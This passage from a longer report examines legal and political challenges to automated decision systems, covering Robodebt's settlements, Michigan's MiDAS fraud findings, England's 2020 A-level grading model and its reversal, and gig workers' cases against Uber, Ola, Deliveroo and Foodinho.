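On 19 November 2019, eight days before the Amato declarations, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. Katherine Prygodicz and five others sued on behalf of everyone who had received a Robodebt letter and then a demand for payment, a group that eventually numbered about 648,000. They claimed their money back on the ground of unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had no legal right to keep it. They also claimed damages for negligence, including for distress.

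In May 2020 the government announced it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Refunds began in July, and the government reduced unpaid debts to zero. It still denied in court that it had to make restitution, arguing that some people had been overpaid even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully. The parties settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial.

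The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. It had already refunded A$707.9 million and promised to refund the rest, so the A$112 million was mainly interest. After deducting A$8.4 million in legal costs up to that point, roughly 394,000 people would share the remainder, an average of about A$263 each.

About 202,000 class members got nothing, but the settlement still barred them from suing again over the same claims. Most had answered the letters with payslips or bank statements, which Centrelink had used to calculate their debts properly. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme tainted any debt it led to, but Justice Murphy thought this argument would probably fail. He approved the settlement in June 2021 and let the 680 objectors leave the class.

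He also thought there was only weak evidence that ministers and senior officials had knowingly broken the law. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

### How an inquiry reopened the settlement

A new government took office in May 2022 and set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. It reported on 7 July 2023 and published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. The claimant must show that an official acted unlawfully, and that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. Misfeasance is much harder to prove than a debt's invalidity, but it can lead to damages for much more than interest.

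Two members of the original class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the original settlement. The government agreed to a new one in 2025. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million to administer the payments, on top of the A$112 million from the original settlement.

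The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration". He thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the years from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled that any official committed misfeasance.

People who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and no fixed limit on aggravated damages. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them can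 also claim. The estimated completion dates are February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028 for the individual claims.

The first settlement paid people automatically, but this one required them to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, though the judge later accepted registrations made by mid-May. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants. Even if all qualify, they are fewer than a third of the people with unlawful debts. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government, so the government may save money when people miss the notice or can't face the process again. The judge expected the fund to cover individual claims almost in full.

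The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' records with information from employers. Some mismatches came from spreading a person's earnings evenly across every week of a three-month period, including weeks they hadn't worked. Robodebt averaged earnings in the same way, but over a longer period.

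When MiDAS detected a mismatch, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had about ten days to answer, but many never saw the questionnaire because they had stopped receiving benefits and no longer checked their accounts. If no answer came, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Unlike Robodebt, which only assessed debts, MiDAS also issued findings of fraud, for which Michigan could charge a penalty of four times the overpayment. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

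In an early review of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings, the agency overturned 93%. Its complete review, finished in 2017, covered 40,195 automated findings and overturned 85%. It also overturned 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Some of the people cleared of fraud had probably still been overpaid through an honest mistake. Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, though those cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud.

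Claimants' lawyers were getting individual fraud findings overturned on appeal, but the agency kept issuing new ones. In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union challenged the whole procedure in federal court, arguing that it denied people due process. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, because federal officials were also concerned about such systems. A 2017 settlement required the agency to review past cases and have employees check new fraud findings. The agency refunded about $21 million.

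A separate case sought damages. The state had demanded almost $20,000 from Grant Bauserman and seized his tax refunds before it admitted that he hadn't committed fraud. He sued in September 2015 for himself and others in his position. The state first argued that the claims were filed too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the day the state took a person's money, not from the day it sent the notice. This allowed Bauserman's claim to continue but excluded one of the other two named plaintiffs. The state then argued that people couldn't claim damages from it for breaches of Michigan's constitution. The court rejected this in July 2022 by four votes to three. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

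In both countries, agencies could lose individual cases and continue as before, because each loss overturned only one debt or fraud finding. They stopped after someone challenged the rule behind all these decisions in a public court. The order of events fits this explanation well, but two cases can't show that a broad lawsuit is always necessary. Compensation took longer and needed separate claims, because a ruling that a debt is invalid doesn't by itself compensate the person for harm they suffered while trying to repay it.

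### What the money didn't repair

The refunds returned people's own money, often years after they had needed it for rent or food. Members of the Australian class told Justice Murphy about their shame at being labelled welfare cheats, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she believed he didn't owe. The Royal Commission knew of several suicides among people with alleged Robodebts. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that families had partly blamed on the scheme, but he didn't order a full review. Refunds couldn't undo the bankruptcies that false fraud findings had caused in Michigan.

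The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to make individual wins harder to ignore. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings on social security and that agencies alert senior officials to significant ones. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

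Some officials have faced consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, and some of those still employed were fined or demoted. In Michigan, the agency's director moved to another post in 2017.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and then reversed its decision. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to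 cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejects.

The anti-corruption body didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove a crime, partly because key admissions made during its investigation couldn't be used in a criminal court.

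## The reversal of England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that 18-year-olds in England usually take to get into university. Nobody sat them in 2020 because of the pandemic, so exam boards issued grades from a statistical model on 13 August. The government abandoned the model four days later, before any court had ruled on it, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years before the Australian government stopped it.

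Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, designed the model but hadn't wanted to use one. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that its first choice was to hold exams with social distancing and its second was to delay them. Ofqual warned ministers in March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for everyone would be "challenging, if not impossible". The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams and directed Ofqual to produce grades with a similar overall pattern to earlier years.

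### How the model set a grade

For each subject, schools and colleges sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Ofqual expected the grades to be too generous, as teachers' predictions usually are. It trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at judging each one against a fixed standard. So for most classes, the model kept the teachers' ranking and replaced their grades.

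Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation, which starts with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. The next step adjusts these results if this year's pupils seem stronger or weaker than earlier ones, judging by their GCSEs, the exams they took at 16. For each grade, the formula is:

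P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of the 2020 class that will get that grade or higher, and C is the share of the school's past pupils who did. To find q and p, the exam boards divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and worked out how often pupils in each band had reached each grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of pupils in the top band had got an A or better, compared with 44.8% in the second band. Applying these rates to the 2020 class gives q, the share that would reach the grade if the school did as well as the national average for such pupils. Applying them to the school's past pupils gives p.

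The boards could not match every pupil to a GCSE record, so r reduces the adjustment. It is the proportion of pupils with matched records in this year's class or among the past pupils, whichever is lower. If nobody had a matched record, r would be zero and the class would get the school's past results without adjustment.

Suppose 25% of a school's past pupils got an A or better in history. The national rates predict 40% for this year's class and 30% for the past pupils, and the boards have matched records for 80%. The class's share is then 25% + 0.8 × (40% − 30%) = 33%. In a class of 30 that comes to 9.9 pupils, so the ten highest-ranked pupils get an A or better.

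A pupil whom the school ranked eleventh therefore gets a B at most, even if her teachers gave her an A. Her own GCSE results hardly help, because even if they had put her in the top national band instead of the second, the class's share of As would rise by only about one percentage point, to 34%, which still allows ten As. She can miss an A because her teachers thought one classmate was slightly better, or because earlier pupils at her school did badly in 2018.

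The same arithmetic gave some students failing grades. In Ofqual's example of a class of 35, the formula predicts that 96.9% of pupils, or 34, will get an E or better, so the pupil ranked last gets a U (ungraded). MPs later objected strongly to students getting a U in an exam they had never sat.

The formula could also hold back an excellent pupil at a school with weak results. In a class of 20, the top-ranked pupil got an A*, the highest grade, only if the predicted share of A* grades was at least 2.5%. If nobody at the school had got an A* in three years, only the GCSE adjustment could raise that share above zero.

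These grades were still provisional. The exam boards gave each pupil a notional mark based on their rank and how close they were to the next grade. They then moved the grade boundaries so that each subject's national results came close to the predicted level. Pupils just above or below a boundary were the first to change grade.

### Why small classes did better

A school's past results are weak evidence of how a class of four will do, so Ofqual made an exception for small groups. It measured a group's size as the harmonic mean of the school's 2020 entries in the subject and its total entries in the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If the result was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula set the number of each grade. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two methods.

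If a class has 8 students and the school had 24 entries over the previous three years, the harmonic mean of the two numbers is 12. The teachers' grades then count for 30% of the class's predicted results and the formula for 70%.

Teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small groups gained from the exception. Ofqual had foreseen this and considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national total down. It decided against this because it would have penalised those pupils for generous grades given to others.

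Private schools tend to have smaller classes than state sixth-form colleges and offer more of the subjects that few pupils take. About 72% of schools entering pupils for Latin had groups small enough to receive their teachers' grades unchanged, compared with 8% for psychology. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than Ofqual had predicted, while in psychology the difference was half a point.

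At independent schools, the share of grades at A or above rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6% under the model. At sixth-form and further education colleges, it rose only from 20.5% to 20.8%. Taylor argued that the model had still reduced independent schools' advantage compared with using teachers' grades for everyone. That may be true, but students compared their results with the previous year's and with other schools', and by that measure independent schools had done best.

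### Ofqual's case for the model

The exam boards' figures, which Ofqual published on results day, show how much higher grades would have been without any adjustment:

| Share of A-level entries in England | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Model's grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each prediction might be reasonable, but some pupils have a bad day every year, and the teachers had not predicted which ones would, so the predictions were too high overall. Universities would have had to choose between many more applicants with top grades, and students from other years would have had to compete with those applicants.

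Ofqual cared at least as much about fairness between schools. There had been no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a pupil's grade could depend on how cautiously the school graded. Some schools seem to have been very cautious. One MP had heard from a teacher whose school would allow only one A* because only one pupil had got one the year before, although Ofqual's guidance didn't require this.

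The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of its grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. But the model still lowered about 25,000 A-level entries by two grades or more, and a student could lose a university place over a single grade.

Ofqual had tested 11 versions of the model by using them to "predict" the known 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen version came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. It predicted the exact grade much less often. When an MP said that accuracy in some subjects was below 50%, Ofqual's research director replied that it varied between subjects. She added that the model was about as consistent as ordinary exam marking, where two senior examiners can disagree about a grade.

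However, the tests had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so Ofqual ranked the pupils in each school by their actual exam marks. This gave the model the correct order of pupils, which nobody could know in 2020. When Ofqual described this substitution, the only drawback it mentioned was that some pupils would tie, though later in the same document it said that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. The figures therefore show how well the model predicted the number of each grade at a school, but leave out teachers' mistakes about who deserved them, which matter just as much to an individual student.

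Ofqual also found no evidence that the model was biased against any social or ethnic group. It had mainly checked whether the gaps between groups were similar to those in earlier years, and they were. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, replied with government figures on the share of students getting a C or above. Compared with teachers' grades, the model lowered that share by 10.4 percentage points in the lower socio-economic group and 8.3 in the higher one. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports the opposite pattern at A and A*, where the share fell more among better-off students. Neither set of figures can show which group's teachers had overestimated grades more, so they don't show whether the model was biased.

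Taylor gave the MPs an example of why a model that was fair to groups could seem so unfair to individuals. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them will miss it when they sit the exam in a normal year. The model was designed to reproduce that outcome, so it had to give some students a lower grade even though none of them had been able to try for the higher one.

Outsiders had little chance to find these problems beforehand. Robert Halfon recounts on his website that in July the committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that the public could examine it. Ofqual released a general description but held back the equations and the definition of a small class until results day, saying that publishing them would have let some students work out their grades early. This was a real problem, but Ofqual could have shown the full model to independent statisticians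 in confidence. It did have ten external advisers, one of them associated with the Royal Statistical Society. Halfon said the society itself had offered to help but couldn't because Ofqual's conditions were too strict.

### From results day to reversal

Scotland's exam authority, which had also adjusted teachers' estimates and lowered about a quarter of them, published results first, on 4 August. After a week of protest, the Scottish government apologised and restored the teachers' grades on 11 August. On 9 August, Taylor (2020) had defended the English approach in a Sunday newspaper, in *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year*.

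Williamson responded to Scotland by promising a new kind of appeal, in which students could challenge a calculated grade using their results in mocks, the practice exams that schools set. He announced the policy even though Ofqual had advised him that it couldn't be sure of making this work, because schools ran mocks in very different ways and many students had taken only some of the papers. On 12 August, the day before results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) still called its approach the fairest available.

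On Thursday 13 August, students learned that the model had lowered about 280,000 A-level grades, and began to protest. According to the Inverness Courier's *Timeline*, education unions and the National Union of Students called on the government to follow Scotland and use teachers' grades. PoliticsHome's *A-level results day arrives amid row over new grade system* reported that students couldn't yet find out how to appeal on the basis of a mock exam, because Ofqual was still writing the rules and expected to publish them the following week.

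On Friday 14 August, the government confirmed the figures on socio-economic groups that Halfon later used. Around the same time, students and campaign groups, including the Good Law Project, began preparing to challenge the grades by judicial review.

On Saturday 15 August, Williamson ruled out any change and said that copying Scotland would lead to "rampant grade inflation". At about 3 p.m., Ofqual published its rules for mock appeals, which Taylor said Williamson's office had approved. The rules didn't allow a mock result to raise a student above the grade the school had submitted. Schools had already certified that grade as the most likely one, and Ofqual thought they would contradict themselves by arguing for a higher one.

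Williamson disagreed. By Taylor's account, he phoned Ofqual's chief regulator at around seven or eight that evening and then Taylor, asking for the board to reconsider. The board met at about ten. Ofqual's *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020) said only that the policy was under review. The board had realised that mock appeals might in effect give 85% or 90% of students their teachers' grades and leave out a minority who had no suitable mock. Appeals would also take time that students waiting for university places didn't have.

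On Sunday 16 August, MPs were also pressing ministers. Simon Jupp, the MP for East Devon, complained that he still couldn't get a clear explanation of how appeals would work. Ofqual and Williamson talked throughout the day, and that evening Ofqual decided that only teachers' grades would produce an orderly result.

On the morning of Monday 17 August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, held crisis talks with Williamson and officials while on holiday in Scotland, according to The London Economic (2020). Ofqual and the government then announced that A-level students would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's. The same rule would apply to GCSE results, due three days later.

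Williamson (2020), in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, said there was more unfairness "than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process". Research Professional News' *Secretary of state says appeal system would have been overwhelmed* reports that he told MPs in September that no appeals system could have coped, however generous its rules. Ofqual had relied on appeals to correct the results it already suspected were wrong, about 0.2% of the total. It had no way to handle students' objections to the whole method.

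### What made the government give way

The government learned very little about the model that weekend. Ofqual had already briefed the prime minister's office on 7 August about the risks for exceptional students, improving schools and subjects with few entries. The grades were the same on Monday as on Thursday. The main change was in the public reaction, which is the best reason to think that political pressure caused the reversal.

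Scotland's decision strengthened that pressure by showing English students that a government could restore teachers' grades within a week, and by prompting Williamson to make a promise about mock exams. Ofqual couldn't carry out that promise, which probably explains why the reversal came on the Monday and not a week or two later.

The lawsuits' influence is harder to judge. No judge had heard them, and in his account of the weekend Taylor mentioned Ofqual's legal duty to award valid grades but not any claim against it. Ministers may still have worried about losing. Taylor's account also calls for some caution, because he was defending Ofqual and placed much of the blame on Williamson.

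Williamson set the policy, while Ofqual designed the model and could refuse an instruction that conflicted with its legal duties. For a few days, each could say the other was responsible. After they disagreed publicly about mock exams, neither could easily defend the grades.

The students also had advantages over people who received Robodebt notices. They all got their results on the same morning, and their schools and parents supported them. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who often thought the mistake was their own. Students in other countries and other kinds of protesters have had much less success.

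In a written statement quoted in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, Taylor said that a "better" algorithm wouldn't have made the results much more acceptable. He told the committee that Scotland had given more weight to teachers' grades and people there had rejected the results too. Johnson, however, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in October 2025 that the government had started with the wrong model.

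Taylor seems mostly right, because no formula could determine how a particular student would have done in an exam. But Ofqual could have reduced the damage. It had discussed contacting students on results day if they had a strong case for appeal, but dropped the idea as less relevant once Williamson promised appeals based on mock exam results.

### A replacement was already on file

The government could move this quickly because it had a fallback ready when it switched the model off. In June, the exam boards had collected a grade for every entry from the student's teachers, and the head of each school had signed a declaration about those grades. The boards only had to compare the two grades they already held for each entry and reissue the higher one, without anyone assessing the students again.

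In Arkansas, by contrast, going back to nurses' judgement would have meant assessing thousands of patients in person. England's fallback of teachers' grades also gave protesters a simple demand, which ministers could easily accept because students kept whichever grade was higher, so no one's result got worse.

Many private candidates, who were not enrolled at a school, had no teacher who knew their work well enough to grade it. This group included adult learners and teenagers educated at home. Ofqual estimated that about 3,300 private candidates received an A-level grade that summer, fewer than usual. The others had to wait for exams in the autumn, and many lost a year as a result.

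### Who gained, and who paid for it

The reversal raised at least one grade for about 68% of A-level candidates, according to *Grading gaps in summer 2020* by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, a study that Ofqual carried out with the education department and the schools inspectorate. For 10.3% of candidates, the model's grades had been at least three grades lower in total than their teachers', for example one grade lower in each of three subjects, or a D instead of an A in a single subject. Among the more popular subjects, the model had lowered 51% of grades in biology but only 23% in product design.

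Noden and colleagues found no sign that poorer students, or those with special educational needs, were more likely to have a gap of three grades. The differences by sex and ethnicity were very small. At a typical school, the estimated chance of such a gap was 15.7% for a white girl and 14.5% for a white boy.

This is reassuring about the treatment of different students in similar schools and subjects. It is less informative about the original complaint that the model treated schools differently, because the researchers adjusted for each student's school and subjects and didn't try to explain why some schools had more of these gaps. They also lacked social data for over 40% of candidates at independent schools and sixth-form colleges, the two types of school that people most wanted to compare.

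The teachers' grades were generous, and fairly evenly so across schools and students. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that they were about half a grade higher on average than exam results from 2018 and 2019. Independent schools and schools in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, while sixth-form colleges gained somewhat less. Apart from earlier exam results, the school and student characteristics the researchers examined together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

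An earlier evaluation by Ofqual (2020) concluded that the model's grades would have stayed closer to the usual pattern between social groups than the final grades did. Ofqual's claim that its model preserved this pattern has therefore held up reasonably well. The claim students cared about most was that the model got their own grade wrong. Nobody can check this because, as Noden and colleagues point out, there is no exam result to compare with either the model's grade or the final one.

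After the reversal, about 15,000 more students met the conditions of their first-choice offer, but many popular courses had already filled up. Durham University offered some students money and a choice of accommodation if they waited a year. Taylor acknowledged that the episode had also caused disruption for the next year's candidates.

The reversal disadvantaged some students whose schools had graded cautiously. Their teachers had given them lower grades than similar students received elsewhere, and the reversal removed the only mechanism for correcting the difference. David Simmonds, a Conservative MP on the committee, said in September that he was getting many more complaints about the reversal than he had about the original A-level results. Students told him that their schools refused to discuss the grades, and disagreeing with a teacher's judgement was not grounds for appeal.

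Students taking vocational qualifications were also harmed. Pearson, a large exam board, withheld results for about 200,000 of them hours before they were due, and regraded about 250,000 more that it had already issued. *COVID-19 and Disadvantage Gaps in England 2020* (2022), by the Education Policy Institute think tank, found that students who took applied general qualifications, a vocational alternative to A-levels, ended up one grade behind similar A-level students across their qualifications. It also found that the gap between disadvantaged students and others aged 16 to 19 widened that year, because disadvantaged students were less likely to be taking the qualifications whose grades rose most.

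## How drivers and couriers challenged platform algorithms

People who drive or deliver through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo get a new automated decision with almost every job, usually while alone in a car or on a bike, so they can't easily compare decisions as England's A-level students could on results day. They have won several cases against platforms that cut them off from work, but fewer over pay.

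Platform software does much of a shift manager's work. It chooses which worker gets each job offer and often sets the fee. It turns customers' ratings and the worker's record of accepting and cancelling jobs into scores that can affect later offers. It also checks for signs of fraud and can deactivate an account, so that the worker can't log in and earn.

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, describes workers who believed that the app sent them fewer orders as they approached a bonus threshold. Others complained that newcomers got more orders and better pay. They may be right, but nobody can confirm this from one phone, because a quiet hour looks the same whether orders are scarce or the app is withholding them. Drivers have therefore put much of their effort into finding out what the software does.

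### The Amsterdam cases

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and one from Portugal brought three cases there. Most belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported them. In one case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate them for alleged fraud. In the other two, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, demanded their data and an explanation of the automated decisions about them.

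The drivers mostly lost the first round in March 2021. Uber told the district court that software flagged possible fraud but that two members of its risk team had to agree before anyone lost an account. Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proved. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the drivers hadn't contested Uber's statement, so the court held that the dismissals weren't solely automated. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, Uber still had to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decision, because it had never told them what they had supposedly done.

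The court also thought the drivers hadn't shown that Uber's matching of cars and passengers affected them seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. It said the same of Ola's earnings profiles and its system for detecting irregularities. The drivers had one clear success on automation. Ola's software fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and the court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind these deductions. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a GDPR right to such an explanation.

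A month later, newspapers reported that, in a separate case, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed by an algorithm. Uber hadn't taken part in the case. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* quotes the company as saying that it had only just learned of the claim and that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". A default judgment is weak evidence of how a court would decide after hearing both sides.

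The drivers did much better on appeal. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by solely automated decisions. This time the court examined what the two employees had done. Under Uber's internal protocols, they were supposed to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. But BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber couldn't explain how they had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that the involvement of the employees, who worked in Kraków, wasn't "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

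The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court took as a sign that a person had really been involved. The court didn't need to decide whether the interviewer had reached the right conclusion.

The appeal court considered decisions about pay and work allocation together. One fare makes little difference to a driver, but Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger, and the court described a driver's income as determined by "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". It ordered Uber to explain how it used automated decisions and profiling to set fares and allocate rides. Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and the scores it used to estimate the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

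An explanation had to cover the factors the software considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, and be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber also had to disclose its internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had a month to hand over the personal data and couldn't provide it as a PDF, because drivers were entitled to a machine-readable format. The companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court said this couldn't justify withholding everything, since they could give a partial explanation without revealing their secrets.

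However, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, points out that software can play a decisive part even when a person makes the final decision, and that Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case. Under the Dutch court's interpretation, a platform that brings in a genuine human reviewer may no longer owe the driver an explanation of how the software worked.

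### Uber's response to the ruling

In October 2023, six months after three drivers won an order on appeal for Uber to explain its decisions, the district court found that Uber still hadn't explained the automated part to two of them. Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions weren't automated. The judge said that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Uber owed the two drivers a penalty of €4,000 a day, which the judge refused to cap. The total had reached €584,000. These details come from the union's own account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* adds that the court accepted the explanation Uber had given the third driver.

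Uber maintained that its staff had carried out meaningful reviews. It also stressed that the April rulings concerned a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. That was legally correct, because other deactivated drivers would have had to make their own requests.

### From a French complaint to an €825 million fine

French drivers went to a regulator instead. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, the GDPR put the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in charge of the case. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and worked with the CNIL on the case.

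The complaint led to three fines, described in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for not informing drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company €290 million for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States. The third fine, announced in August 2026, six years after the complaint, was €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine.

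The third fine concerned deactivations between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's software suspected fraud, it suspended the driver's account automatically. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software looked for signs such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Low customer ratings also led to suspension, and to permanent removal if they persisted. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. Because no human was involved, the authority didn't have to decide how much human review is enough, which was the harder question before the appeal court.

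Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports a slightly different answer, that Uber *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently by automated means alone. Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) confirms that no court has given a final decision and that Uber has stopped the violations.

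Drivers probably benefit more from the change in Uber's practice than from the fine, since none of the money goes to them. Uber's current policies include human review and a way to contest a suspension. The conduct the regulator punished ended in 2022, while both the investigation and the Amsterdam lawsuits were under way. That timing suggests outside pressure helped, though Uber may have had other reasons to change. The size of the fine may also make other platforms more careful. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The law allows up to 4%.

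### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Deliveroo riders in Italy contested a ranking that few of them could avoid. They booked their working hours a week ahead, and those with the best scores could book first. The busiest and best-paid hours had often gone by the time everyone else could book. The score depended on how often riders worked at peak weekend times and whether they turned up for the sessions they had booked. Riders could lose points if they cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice or didn't log in near the start of a session.

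Three local branches of CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court ruled that the company's ranking of riders was discriminatory. The software treated every late cancellation alike, so a rider who was ill or on strike lost points just like one who had changed their mind. This is indirect discrimination, where a rule is the same for everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Here the group was people who exercised their right to strike. The judge noted that Deliveroo already made some exceptions, for example when its own app had failed, so it could have made others.

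Deliveroo objected that the unions hadn't produced any rider who had suffered discrimination. Italian law didn't require this, because it lets a union challenge a practice that may deter people from striking. This made the case much easier to bring than the Amsterdam ones. The unions didn't need the source code either, since the booking rules were known and Deliveroo hadn't shown the court that the ranking worked differently.

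The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. Deliveroo didn't have to stop the ranking, because it had abandoned that booking system a few weeks earlier.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then applied the GDPR to similar systems. In the summer of 2021 it fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, €2.6 million, and Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. It also ordered Foodinho to check that the data behind its scores was accurate, prevent customers' ratings from producing discriminatory results, and let riders contest decisions and get a human to review them.

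In October 2022, Foodinho rider Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery, and the platform afterwards sent his account an automated deactivation message. The Garante opened a new investigation, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million and banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. It found that Foodinho was still scoring riders and assigning orders automatically without giving riders proper access to human intervention. This was one of the main faults it had found in 2021, which suggests that nobody had checked compliance closely in between.

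### A right to contest deactivation in Seattle

Drivers in most of the United States have no equivalent of the GDPR to rely on, but a few places have passed laws on deactivation. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect in January 2025 and covers delivery workers and some other gig workers. A platform must normally give 14 days' notice, have a person review the decision, hand over the records behind it and let the worker challenge it. It can act immediately in cases of serious misconduct. These rules apply whether or not software made the decision, so nobody has to argue about how much a human was involved.

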